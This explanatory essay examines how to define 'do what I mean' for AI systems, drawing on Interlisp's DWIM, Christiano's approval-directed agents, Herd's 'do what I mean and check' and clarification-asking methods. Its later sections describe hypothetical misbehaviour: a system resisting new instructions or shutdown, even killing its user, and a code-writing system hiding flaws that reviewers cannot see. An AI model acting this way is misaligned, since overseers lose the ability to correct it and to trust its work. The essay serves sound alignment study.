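# How to define "do what I mean" for AI systems without writing it in code

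## What "do what I mean" asks of a machine

"Do what I mean", or DWIM, means that a computer system follows what the user intended by a request, including what the user left unsaid. The phrase began around 1970 as the name of an error corrector for programmers. Artificial intelligence researchers now use it for a larger aim, that a system able to act by itself, with access to files, money or machinery, should carry out an instruction as the person giving it intended. They disagree about how to define that aim. Some define it by a procedure in which the system predicts how the user would judge a plan, asks when it is unsure of the prediction, and drops whatever the user would veto. Others say this procedure leaves its hardest terms undefined, and want a definition in mathematics or in a form that a machine can check.

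Suppose a member of a team types "make room on the team's shared server before tonight's backup" to an AI system that has permission to move and delete files. A colleague would probably know what to do, but the request leaves out a lot. It does not specify how much space to free or which files matter. Size is a poor guide, since the largest folder on the disk may hold last year's discarded test runs or the only copy of a dataset that took months to collect. The request also does not specify whose files the system may touch, and the person typing may have every right to clear their own folders but none to touch a colleague's. Nor does it specify whether the system may do anything that nobody can undo. Moving a file to an archive disk is reversible, but deleting it often is not, and deletion is riskier before tonight's backup because anything the team saved since the last one may exist in a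 single place.

The words also allow plans that no colleague would consider. Erasing the whole disk makes room. Cancelling the backup removes the deadline.

### Why obeying the words fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates this kind of failure with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user specifies the outcome with a "future function" rather than in English. The function gives each outcome a probability of being reset, so outcomes with a low reset probability tend to happen. In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with an elderly mother inside. The user holds up her photograph so the device's scanners can identify her, then makes the reset probability fall as her distance from the centre of the building grows. The gas main explodes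 and hurls her body into the air, which gives the outcome a low reset probability because it carries her away from the centre.

Adding exceptions does not help much. When the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that the user asked for her to be further away but wanted her to go on living. He adds that even "living" falls short, since the user also cares whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her, and (somewhat less) whether the family dog dies fetching a fireman. A list of exceptions long enough to cover all this would become a table of the user's verdicts on every possible course of events. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that a finite description of that morality exists but denies that it is short.

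The Outcome Pump has a crude veto called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function assigns a huge negative value to the user pressing it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it. The penalty applies only to pressing the button, so the user's death doesn't trigger it.

The Pump has no user model, meaning a part that predicts what a given person wants, believes, would say or would approve. It has only a target and enormous power to hit it. The essay is therefore strong evidence against giving a short written target to a powerful search process, but much weaker evidence about a machine that can predict the user's horror at an exploding building. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay concerns the complexity of human values, which matters for what one would have to get a superintelligent machine to want. He rejected the reading that such a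 machine would be unable to understand or predict those values. In the server example, the corresponding worry is that a system could correctly predict that the team would object to an empty disk, but that this prediction would have no influence on what it deletes.

### Trying to do what someone wants

AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later called this "intent alignment", for instance in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He compares such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, know too little about H's preferences or fail to foresee a side effect, and still count as aligned, because the term covers only motives, not knowledge or ability.

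Christiano made the point precise with a distinction from philosophy of language. Suppose A goes out to buy apples for H, believing that H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The statement "A is trying to do what H wants" is false on the *de re* reading, which concerns the particular thing A is trying to do, because H does not want apples. It is true on the *de dicto* reading, which concerns the description A is trying to satisfy, and this is the reading Christiano intended. An aligned system has the same aim when it decides whether to ask H which fruit to buy. It weighs how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be, and it can also misjudge these and fail to ask when it should.

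Under this definition, a system that deletes a colleague's results from the server because it honestly took them for scratch files was aligned when it did so, even though the user lost the files. Others define alignment by behaviour instead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", which requires the agent both to understand those intentions and to achieve them robustly. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, identify several rival ideals that now share the name "AI alignment". One of them, which they call Task Reliability, counts a system as misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible, so the honest mistake on the server would count as misalignment. DWIM as defined above also concerns behaviour, and Christiano's condition supplies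 the part of it that the Outcome Pump most obviously lacks.

He called this definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody has settled what "trying" means for a machine. He thought "what H wants" was a bigger problem than "trying", and that defining it in a way that could guide an AI system's behaviour was an unsolved part of the alignment problem.

### The first system called DWIM

Decades earlier, Warren Teitelman had written DWIM, a program that guessed what its user intended and acted on the guess, in a domain narrow enough for the guess to be good. He wrote it at Bolt, Beranek and Newman for a version of the programming language Lisp that was later named Interlisp. His *History of Interlisp* (2008) dates DWIM to 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968 and cites a 1969 publication of his, so the earlier date is probably right. By his account, the idea came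 to him one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. Any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have recognized what he was trying to type, even without knowing what the program was for, and he asked himself why the computer couldn't do the same.

The Lisp interpreter normally stopped with an error when it reached an undefined name. With DWIM switched on, it first called a correction program, which compared the unknown word with a list of words that would make sense at that point. According to *Automatic Error Correction*, the DWIM chapter in an early edition of the Interlisp manual, the measure of closeness rises with the length of the longer word and falls with the number of disagreements between the two. PRTTYPRNT and PRETTYPRINT differ by two letters, as do CS and CONS, but the first pair is closer because the words are longer. Common typing errors,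 such as a doubled letter or two letters in the wrong order, did not count as disagreements. The program acted only on a single best match. It would probably return CONS for VONS, but it returned nothing for CONZ, which is equally close to CONS and COND.

DWIM also had a simple model of the user. To correct a mistyped function name, it searched a list of functions the user called often, and it moved each word it chose to the front of its list. The manual gives the example of a badly typed definition of the factorial function. In one run, DWIM repaired five errors in it, including misspelled names and digits typed in place of parentheses, and the computation returned the correct value, 6, for the factorial of 3.

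The later *Interlisp-D Reference Manual* describes two modes that let users choose how much freedom to give DWIM. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, DWIM displayed a proposed correction and waited for approval. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections immediately and printed a notice. DWIM always behaved as if in TRUSTING mode for commands typed for immediate execution, but it asked in either mode about some riskier guesses, such as reading a 9 as an unshifted parenthesis. When asked, the user could type Y or N, or press the space bar for unlimited time to think. If the user did nothing for a set number of seconds, DWIM chose an answer, which was initially yes for spelling corrections. Teitelman recalled that people would start a computation, go for coffee and come back to find it complete, with several corrections made in their absence.

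Counting silence as consent was defensible because mistakes did little harm. An error had already occurred, so the user would have had to step in anyway, and an UNDO command could reverse a bad correction. The early chapter, based on experience with "perhaps fifty different users", reports that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction. This is a designer's view of his own program, since Teitelman wrote the manual (his name is on the title page of the 1974 *Interlisp Reference Manual*). Both versions of the chapter say that a wrong guess does no harm, except that a correction might start a destructive computation and lose information before the user could interrupt. Both add that this had not yet happened.

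The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, has a well-known anecdote about *DWIM* guessing wrong. The entry gives no date, source or name for the victim, and Teitelman's history does not mention the incident. In the story, Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the research centre he joined in 1972. A programmer there wanted to free some disk space and typed "delete \*$" to remove the backup copies, which the editor marked with a dollar sign. There were none. The feature reported that it had found no match, interpreted the command as "delete \*", and began to delete every file on the disk. The programmer stopped it after about half a dozen.

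The story is about the command interpreter, not the Lisp corrector, so it does not contradict the manual. Whether or not it is true, it describes a possible accident, and the request behind it is nearly the same as the one about the server. The guess was good by the measure of closeness, since it differed by only one character from what the programmer had typed. But that measure did not account for the harm a wrong guess could do, and the programmer could not undo the deletion as he could have undone a bad guess in Lisp.

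### Code-level and operational definitions

The same entry records DWIMC, "Do What I Mean, Correctly", a joke from the years when proving programs correct was in fashion. Such a proof needs a formal specification, which states the required behaviour in mathematics or code precisely enough that there is only one answer to whether a program complies. People who ask for a "code-level" definition of DWIM want something like this, but they may mean any of three different things.

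Some people mean an objective written as a program, which the machine then pursues. The Outcome Pump's future function is an example. For the server, the objective might be a single line of code that returns the number of free bytes when the backup runs. Such an objective can run today, but Yudkowsky warns against it in his essay because the machine may sacrifice anything the programmer left out.

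Others mean an idealised mathematical definition, one that settles what the system should do whether or not any real computer could work it out. Yudkowsky has asked for this too, in an exchange with Christiano attached to *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. He would accept a Python program that runs on a "hypercomputer", an imaginary machine without the limits of ordinary computation, and he named as his standard AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no physical computer can run in full. A definition at that level for the server might consider every possible set of deletions, compute all the consequences of each for the team, and rank them by a stated formula. Nobody could run it, but writing it down would help people see whether the formula was right before they worried about approximating it. This demand is consistent with the essay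 on wishes, because the essay attacks short objectives that omit most of what people care about, while Yudkowsky asked Christiano for a definition that leaves nothing unspecified.

The least demanding version of "do what I mean" requires a checkable specification of one task. Arbital's page on AI systems that carry out limited orders, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort, suggests that describing how to carry out one such order safely might be simpler than describing everything of value, even if the order is as large as curing cancer without killing the patients. The page still calls this a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Making room on a server is much easier to specify. A team could require 200 gigabytes free by eleven o'clock, no change to any file outside a named folder, and a verified copy on the archive disk of everything removed. A short script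 can test all of that, but a system could meet every requirement and still do something the team didn't intend, such as moving a dataset that a colleague's overnight job was about to read.

An operational definition gives a procedure to carry out or test, instead of saying in formal terms what the thing is. Mineralogists, for example, have long ranked minerals by hardness according to which ones scratch which, a test that requires no theory of crystals. An operational definition of DWIM for the server could have four steps: list the files to remove, predict how each owner would react, ask the owner when the prediction is unsure, and take off the list any file its owner would refuse to lose. Two engineers could follow those steps and compare their results without having a formula for what the team wants.

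A definition can be written in code without formalizing intention. Teitelman's DWIM was code throughout, with an exact measure of how close two words were and exact rules for when to ask the user, but it contained no formal account of intention. It took the nearest word it recognized as what the user meant and left the user to object. Procedures for present-day AI systems, such as Christiano's approval-directed agents and Seth Herd's "do what I mean and check", rely instead on a prediction of what a person would approve, which is far harder to inspect than a list of words.

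## Defining intent by prediction, checks and vetoes

The procedures that come closest to an operational definition of intent all use a person's reaction to what a system is about to do. The system can predict that reaction or ask for it. Either way, nobody has to write down what the person wants. Engineers can also test such a definition. If a system predicts that a colleague would object to losing a folder, someone can ask the colleague.

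### Ranking actions by predicted approval

Christiano has worked out one version in detail, which he calls approval-directed behaviour. He sets it out on Arbital's *Approval directed agents* with a person named Hugh and a machine named Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is the overseer, meaning the person whose judgement the agent predicts. Christiano gives the rule in words, but it is easy to put in symbols:

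chosen action = the *a* that maximises E[R(*a*)]

R(*a*) is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give action *a*. E is the average of the ratings Arthur thinks Hugh might give, weighted by probability.

Christiano makes R more definite for a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each action, the system considers an imaginary Hugh who understands the current situation, has a few hours to think, and must then rate the action on the scale from 0 to 1. The system picks the action with the highest rating. Christiano chose a few hours because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he is living in a simulation. An answer reached in a few hours stays close to ordinary life and is easier to predict.

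Suppose the system thinks there is a 70% chance that the server's largest folder holds discarded test runs and a 30% chance that it holds the only copy of a dataset. It predicts a rating of 0.9 for deleting the folder in the first case and 0 in the second, so deletion has an expected rating of 0.63. Moving the folder to the archive disk might get 0.85 in both cases, and asking the user might get 0.8, so the system moves the folder. Erasing the whole disk gets a rating close to zero, although nobody wrote a rule against it. Asking doesn't need a separate rule either, because the system predicts a rating for it as it does for any other action.

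An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so this design's decisions can be no better than the less able of the two could make. An approval-directed chess program would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good moves. Christiano replies that the imaginary Hugh has advantages the real one lacks. He can spend hours on a decision that nobody would pay a real person to consider for that long, and he has powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate small steps, such as which line of play to explore next, and many small approved steps might add up to better chess than Hugh could play. The real Hugh can oversee many such agents while doing something else.

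Christiano prefers approval to a fixed goal mainly because it makes mistakes easier to correct. A machine with the wrong goal might never correct it. With an approval-directed agent, designers have to decide much less in advance, because in an unforeseen situation the agent does whatever its overseer would most approve of. It can also repair its own reasoning or accept a better overseer if the current one would approve of the change.

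He also expects its failures to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent does lacklustre work but does not energetically pursue a distorted version of his values. Hugh will probably notice the poor work. Arbital's *Act based agents* extends the argument to all systems that serve a user's short-term preferences. Even with a very poor model of people, a system can predict that a user would not approve of being killed. With a somewhat wrong model, it will still ask the user rather than manipulate them, and the user's answers will improve the model. Christiano compares this to a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviour around the right interpretation, where every landing point eventually leads to the same place.

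The argument is plausible for small errors, but Christiano offers no experiment to support it. It is weaker for a system that searches hard for a high rating, since the search may find an action that Hugh overrates. Christiano suggests choosing the agent's internal steps by approval too, so that the agent would look for errors in Hugh's ratings only if Hugh approved of doing so. He regards it as an open question whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goals appearing inside it.

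The way Hugh rates actions also affects how much risk Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives. Christiano proposes that Hugh should penalise a collapse heavily and needless caution only slightly. Hugh could give 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses but 0.995 for an unnecessary detour. The detour then has an expected rating of about 0.995, and Arthur takes it. Alternatively, Hugh could judge the decision by what Arthur knew, and give driving a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Without one of these corrections, a system on the server would delete any folder that was probably junk.

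Christiano also considers systems that cannot take a question in English. For a system that handles only exact mathematical statements, he has drafted algorithmic definitions of what a person would approve on reflection, though he is "pretty hesitant" about them. Another design learns from examples of Hugh's ratings and predicts what Hugh would enter next, but Christiano would not use it where the stakes are high. Current language models are closest to the English-language case, because a designer can ask them the question about Hugh in plain words.

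### Discarding plans the user would refuse

A system can also use predicted reactions only to reject plans, without ranking the rest. *Would this be a solution to the problem of literal-Genie omniscient AIs?*, a short blog post by Ben Wheatley (2017), comes close to this idea. It responds to a thought experiment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, in which a machine with a perfect model of reality and no ethics is told to collect as many stamps as possible. Wheatley proposes that, for every instruction, the machine should measure its success by how the person would have reacted if they had heard its plan when they gave the instruction.

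Wheatley wrote this as a reward, so his machine would look for the plan with the best reaction. Turned into a veto, the condition becomes a rule with an objection threshold:

discard plan *x* if P(*x*) > *t*

Here P(*x*) is the probability that the user would have objected to plan *x* if they had heard it when they gave the instruction, and *t* is the highest probability of objection that the designer will accept. The notation and the threshold are reconstructions. The system then carries out the remaining plan that does the task best, or goes back to the user if no plans remain.

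Suppose the designer sets *t* at 5% and the system considers four ways to make room on the server. It predicts an objection with probability 99.9% if it erases the disk, 30% if it deletes the largest folder, 4% if it deletes the test runs, and 1% if it moves them to the archive disk. Only the last two plans fall below the threshold. If the system then prefers the quickest plan, it deletes the test runs, although archiving them would be safer and almost as good. Lowering *t* to 2% leaves only the archiving plan. The veto doesn't rank the remaining plans, so the system needs a separate measure of success, which may be as crude as speed or free bytes. A crude measure does far less damage when the system uses it only to choose among plans the user would accept.

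This rule treats all objections alike because P(*x*) measures only how likely an objection is. A user might object to a plan because it would slow the server for ten minutes or because it would destroy a year's work. A designer could set a stricter threshold for plans that nobody can undo, but would then have to specify which plans those are.

The predicted veto fixes one fault of the Outcome Pump's regret button, which the user had to be alive to press. The veto is predicted before the plan starts, so it does not depend on the user surviving the plan. Nobody told in advance that the gas main would explode would agree to the plan, so the veto rules it out.

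Wheatley's wording also specifies that the judge is the user as they were when they gave the instruction, so nothing the system does afterwards can change the verdict. In a later proposal, *Alignment*, Oleg Trott (2024) would similarly tell a very capable language model to do what a chosen person, as they were before superintelligent AI existed, would have wanted after careful consideration. He argues that the trouble comes from trying to control something that can manipulate its controllers, and that it cannot manipulate an earlier version of the person.

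An imaginary user who knows only what the real user knew when making the request can't take later information into account, though. Suppose the user types the request at five o'clock, and at six a colleague writes that she still needs the test runs. At five the user would have agreed to delete them, so the rule, taken literally, allows the deletion. To prevent this, the designer has to give the imaginary user the colleague's message, and then decide what else that user should know.

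Wheatley thought that a system could learn what people approve of by telling them stories and finding out which endings they called happy or sad. He admitted he had no expertise in the field, and he reported no test. He anticipated the objection that no real machine models the world perfectly. He answered that a machine with an imperfect model can do harm, and can also use that model to try to predict what someone would have wanted.

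### Inferring the meaning, then checking

A system could follow either of these rules without speaking to the user again. AI safety researcher Seth Herd's proposal, "do what I mean and check" (DWIMAC), consults the real user. The system works in four steps:

1. Infer what the user probably meant, using what it has learned about how people use language.
2. Make a plan and predict its consequences.
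3. If the predicted consequences pass a threshold the user has set, or if plausible readings of the request conflict, summarise the plan and ask.
4. Otherwise, act.

This is a selective version of the CAUTIOUS mode in Teitelman's DWIM, because the system asks only when the consequences are large or it has real doubt. For the server, a user might require a check before any deletion of more than ten gigabytes. The system would then delete a few small temporary files without asking, but it would ask before removing a large folder, even if it was sure what the folder contained.

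In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) uses a good employee to illustrate the behaviour he wants from AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and reason across most kinds of intellectual work). When the boss first asks for a set of reports, the employee confirms which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. If the boss asks them to raise sales of one model, they don't take customers from another, because the boss might not want that. If the boss asks them to create a European division, they present possible plans before committing to one, since each would open some opportunities and close others. They also don't spend the whole budget or switch off their phone, because that would make it harder to follow the next instruction.

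Herd distinguishes DWIMAC from value learning, his term for methods in which a machine works out what people want and then pursues it. A DWIMAC system learns what people tend to mean by their words and aims to do what they say. Herd illustrates the difference with an employee who is quite sure that the boss, deep down, wants a holiday. The employee still doesn't arrange a month's cover without asking, because the boss would probably dislike someone else making that decision. A DWIMAC system doesn't even have a general aim of being helpful, since the system would then have to decide what "helpful" means.

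Herd sees a practical advantage in this because a developer would not have to settle ethics before switching the system on, and people could change their minds as they learned more. They could also tell the system to stop, to explain how it would interpret a future command, or to be honest about its faults. He thinks these conversations could turn a roughly aligned system into a better aligned one if its abilities grow slowly enough for people to ask the right questions.

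DWIMAC is less separate from value learning than the holiday example suggests. The employee protects sales of the other model because the boss might care about them, although the boss never mentioned them. A server system likewise needs some idea of what the team values, or it won't recognise when a consequence is large enough to check. DWIMAC still needs less of this knowledge than a system that acts on its own view of what is best, because it only has to notice that a dataset might matter, and the user can then say whether it does.

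Herd himself warns that a very capable system that took "follow instructions" to an extreme might kill the user after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt the work. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he became less confident that the approach would be easy, but more confident that developers would try it. Current training rewards a system for completing the last instruction it received, so a capable system sent to fetch coffee has a reason to resist any new order. If the system gives priority to the next instruction instead, it has a reason to resist being shut down, since no instruction follows a shutdown. Herd suggests a ranked list of standing orders with shutdown at the top, which he says feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack". He has no good answer for how the system should identify its principal (the person or body whose instructions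 it should follow) or what it should do when principals disagree. He expects that predicting the outcome of a major request before carrying it out would help more the better the system is at predicting, but would not be foolproof.

A review posted under the 2024 essay points to a different drawback by comparing DWIMAC with CAST (Corrigibility as Singular Target), Max Harms's proposal to make openness to correction a system's only goal. The reviewer considers DWIMAC slightly less likely to cause harm, but less useful when danger arrives faster than the principal can give instructions. In such cases, CAST would guess what the principal wanted. If the server's disk began to fail at three in the morning, a system that had to wait for instructions could lose the files.

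### When a question is worth asking

In Herd, the user sets the threshold for a check. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to calculate one. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied it to LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and offered to schedule meetings. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. For each new message, it estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in the calendar without asking.

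To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz compares the expected value of each, given the probability *p* that the user has the goal. Suppose an unwanted intervention does harm F and a missed chance to help does harm M. Acting is better when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F, or equivalently when *p* is greater than F / (F + M). If an unwanted calendar window does 1 unit of harm and a missed meeting does 3, LookOut should act when *p* is above 25%. Asking the user is a third option, but the dialogue may bother them needlessly.

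The server request needs a comparison between acting on the likeliest reading and asking first. Suppose a wrong reading would cost the team 400 minutes of work, a question costs the user 5 minutes, and the system thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misread the request. Then:

- acting at once costs 0.10 × 400 = 40 minutes on average;
- asking costs 5 minutes, if the answer settles the matter.

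The system should ask. It should act without asking only when the chance of error times 400 is less than 5, which means a chance of error below 1.25%. Herd estimated in 2024, without giving a source, that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. An accuracy of 90% would fall well short of the 98.75% required here.

The user's answer may not settle the matter. If a 2% chance of error remained, asking would lose an expected 5 + 0.02 × 400 = 13 minutes, still much less than the 40 expected from acting on the guess. The user may also have gone home. If waiting until morning meant missing tonight's backup, and the team counted that as a loss of 60 minutes, acting on the guess would be better than waiting.

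A reversible plan can be better than either deleting the files or asking first. Suppose the system moves the files to the archive disk instead, and undoing a mistake takes 30 minutes. With a 10% chance of error, the expected loss is 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes the question takes. Asking saves time on average only when a mistake takes more than 50 minutes to fix. Moving the files fits Horvitz's advice that an uncertain program should often do less, but do it correctly.

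*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that builds this kind of calculation into assistants based on language models. A language model proposes several things the user might have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much each would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the value of asking, minus the burden on the user, is higher than the value of acting now. If the user can correct a finished action, REVOIR simulates those corrections too.

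In household tasks where the assistant had to discover a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than a policy of always asking. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking when the user could easily correct its answer. Language models played the users in these experiments and answered whenever the assistant asked, so although the results support the rule for deciding when to ask, they don't show how busy people would respond. More than 40% of the preferences also went unmet, so a good rule for asking does not by itself give a system a good understanding of the user.

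Other methods ask when the system's confidence falls below a fixed level. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that such levels need tuning for each task and that some methods ignore the stakes. A 5% chance of error might be fine for a temporary file but not for a dataset. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Herd's threshold avoids the objection about stakes because it applies to the size of the consequences, not the system's confidence.

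Reducing uncertainty can itself be a reason to ask a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, but also requires the answer to help the system use its tools. The second condition matters because a question can reduce uncertainty without being useful. Suppose two folders hold equally worthless test runs of the same size, and the system can't tell which one the user meant. Asking would remove all of that uncertainty, but the answer would make no difference to the team. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this criticism of methods that measure only the information gained.

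The expected-cost rule can fail because it depends on the system's estimate of its own error. If the system believes the chance of a misreading is 1%, it calculates an average loss of 4 minutes and does not ask, but if the true chance is 10%, the average loss is 40 minutes. For high-stakes decisions, Christiano's page on approval suggests that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur correctly predicts his answer, so that Arthur will also ask when it is confident but wrong. DWIMAC likewise requires a check when the consequences are large, however confident the system is. Some of these checks will look wasteful in the calculation, but they protect against a wrong value of *p*.

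Current systems seem more likely to ask too few questions than too many. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several tests of language models on unclear requests. In one, ten models asked for clarification too rarely, and the problem worsened as conversations went on. In another, agents with software tools tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. More reasoning does not reliably fix this, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

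### How much of the user a system models

The procedures require different amounts of knowledge about people. Yudkowsky's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, on Arbital, helps to compare them. It sets out six levels for an advanced AI system that carries out limited tasks, and at each level the system models more about its user. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the server.

| Level | What the system models | "Make room on the server" |
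|---|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | The task alone; people must vet every side effect | Proposes to erase the disk and relies on the user's veto |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Things that people generally care about | Avoids any file that exists in only one place |
| Do What You Know I Understood | What the user expects to happen | Reports that the archive disk erases its contents after 30 days, which the user seems not to know |
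| Do What I Know I Mean | The user's psychology and preferences | Works out that the user wants the backup to succeed, and frees enough space for it |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | What the user might decide after learning something more | Warns that a colleague's unfinished paper depends on the "old" data |
| Extrapolated volition | What the user would want if they knew more and had thought longer | Might reorganise all the team's storage, because a wiser user would have ordered it |

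Yudkowsky's example is a request to cure a patient's cancer. At the lowest level, the user may have to veto plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient, because the system starts without the information that the patient's survival matters. One level up, the system has a general concept of human health, so it needs fewer rounds of questions before it produces a plan that seals the blood vessels it cuts. At the fourth level, it could read a large amount of online writing, build a model of human psychology, and guess that the user wants the patient to be healthier.

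At the fifth level, he cautions that when the system predicts that a further fact would change the user's mind, it should normally tell the user the fact. Acting on the predicted change of mind would make sense only if people trusted the model a great deal. Telling the user leaves the decision with them, and is close to Herd's treatment of the boss's holiday.

The predicted veto needs at least the second level, because the system has to know what people tend to object to. DWIMAC belongs around the fourth level and uses checks to make up for gaps in the model. Christiano's overseer, who thinks for a few hours with a full understanding of the situation, goes somewhat beyond what the user would say now. Trott's careful judge goes further towards extrapolated volition.

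A higher level is not always better. Yudkowsky warns that generating plans from a model of the user gives a system a very complicated goal, which would be harder to train and more likely to break. He thinks the danger may be smaller if the model only flags problems in plans from another source. This is a reason to use predicted reactions to veto actions rather than to choose every action.

He also worries that users will stop checking when the system is right 99% of the time, in a setting that requires 99.999999%. In the ask-or-act calculation, a system with 99% accuracy can reasonably skip a 5-minute question if a mistake would lose less than 500 minutes. The server example meets this condition, since a 1% chance of losing 400 minutes is an expected loss of only 4 minutes. At 99.999999% accuracy, the limit rises to 500 million minutes, or about 950 years of one person's time. Accuracy that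 suits office work would therefore be far too low for a system whose mistakes could kill large numbers of people.

### Terms the procedures leave undefined

Engineers could build a version of each procedure today, but they would have to define several terms that the procedures leave undefined.

- Approval-directed agents depend on what it means for Hugh to have "understood the current situation" and on what makes an action "good". The designer must also decide which actions to put before him, and whether "Hugh" may be a better-informed or differently minded version of the real person.
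- The predicted veto does not define an objection, or say whether a mild complaint counts as one. It also leaves open how much detail the imaginary user hears about the plan, what that user knows, and how far into the future a plan's effects extend. On a shared server, it has to say whose objection counts.
- DWIMAC leaves "what I mean" to the system's learned sense of language. It has no measure for the size of a consequence and no test for when two readings conflict. It does not say what a plan summary must include for the user's "yes" to count as agreement to the whole plan, or who the principal is.
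- The DWIM hierarchy does not say which parts of the world are "significant" to people, or where basic extrapolation of a user's wishes ends and a full theory of their volition begins.
- The ask-or-act calculation needs a list of possible readings, a probability for each, and a cost for acting on the wrong one. The figure of 400 minutes already assumes that someone can say what the team would lose and how much it matters to them.

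## The case for a formal specification

These gaps would matter little if a roughly correct reading of each term were good enough. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd argues that it is, at least to start with. Critics of the proposal accept that DWIM is probably a good target for a powerful system, provided someone can specify it with mathematical precision, but they doubt that the rough knowledge of human meaning in today's language models is enough.

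### Why a rough definition may fail

The critics' main reason is that much about the world is still undiscovered, from facts of fundamental physics to social and philosophical principles. A very capable system might discover some of these, and some might bear on an ordinary request in ways its user had no chance to consider. The system would then have to apply its idea of "what the user meant" to cases very different from those it learned from. A correct definition would cover them, but a roughly correct one might go badly wrong. In one strange example, which its inventor does not mean literally, the system concludes that aliens are attacking it and that blowing up the planet is the most faithful way to carry out the request.

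A small version of the problem can arise on the server. Suppose the system is about to delete the "duplicate" files when it discovers that a fault has been corrupting the team's backups for months, so those files are now the only good copies. The system can tell the user, who will know what to do, but the critics worry about discoveries that a user could not evaluate even after being told.

Another example is a system trained to write computer code. Reviewers look for security holes and reward the system when they find none. This works while the reviewers are better at finding holes than the system is at hiding them. Once the system can write flaws that no reviewer would notice, flawed code earns the same reward as sound code. The reviewers were always rewarding "code with no holes that a human can see" rather than "code with no holes", but the difference only began to matter when the system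 became more capable.

Critics also expect errors to compound, because a complicated command requires the system to interpret the user many times. Suppose each interpretation has a probability *e* of going disastrously wrong, the errors are independent, and a single one ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* interpretations safely is then:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 1%, a task with 100 interpretations ends safely about 37% of the time, and a task with 1,000 almost never does. At the 99.999999% reliability that Yudkowsky mentions, the system would have about a 99% chance of avoiding disaster after a million interpretations.

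This arithmetic assumes that nobody catches an error before it does harm. If the user caught 99 of every 100 errors in time, the rate of uncaught errors would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and the task with 100 interpretations would end safely about 99% of the time. Herd relies on DWIMAC's checks for this kind of correction.

The critics reply that the checks depend on the same definition. If the system misunderstands what the user means, it may also misjudge which consequences are large and what a plan summary should mention. It would then fail to ask about the plans it most needed to ask about. So the user's 99% catch rate might hold for misread file names but be much lower for the errors that matter most. The strength of the compounding argument depends on how strongly misunderstanding the user correlates with failing to check, and nobody has measured this in a highly capable system.

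If a system is unsure what "do what I mean" requires, telling it to do what the designer means by that phrase doesn't help, because it can follow this instruction only if it already knows how to do what someone means. The phrase has many possible interpretations. For example, a person who excitedly orders a cure for ageing could mean exactly what they are picturing or whatever they would order after long thought.

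This recursion argument shows that an instruction can't supply the definition, but not that a system needs one, since people learn to follow each other's meaning without defining it. The critics think people manage this partly because they share a sense of when to stop interpreting. A colleague asked to make room on the server might wonder what the team needs the files for, but wouldn't go on to ask whether the team's research is worth doing and then reorganise the department around the answer. Each step resembles the one before it, and where interpretation becomes excessive depends on a complicated human sense of what is normal, so a machine without that sense has no obvious place to stop.

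Specifying precisely where an AI system should stop does not necessarily require a complete theory of ethics. One critic of Herd's approach thinks crude, hard-coded limits on a system's reasoning are more likely to work the first time than an elegant theory of value. But he thinks current AI theory is too weak to support even these stopgaps.

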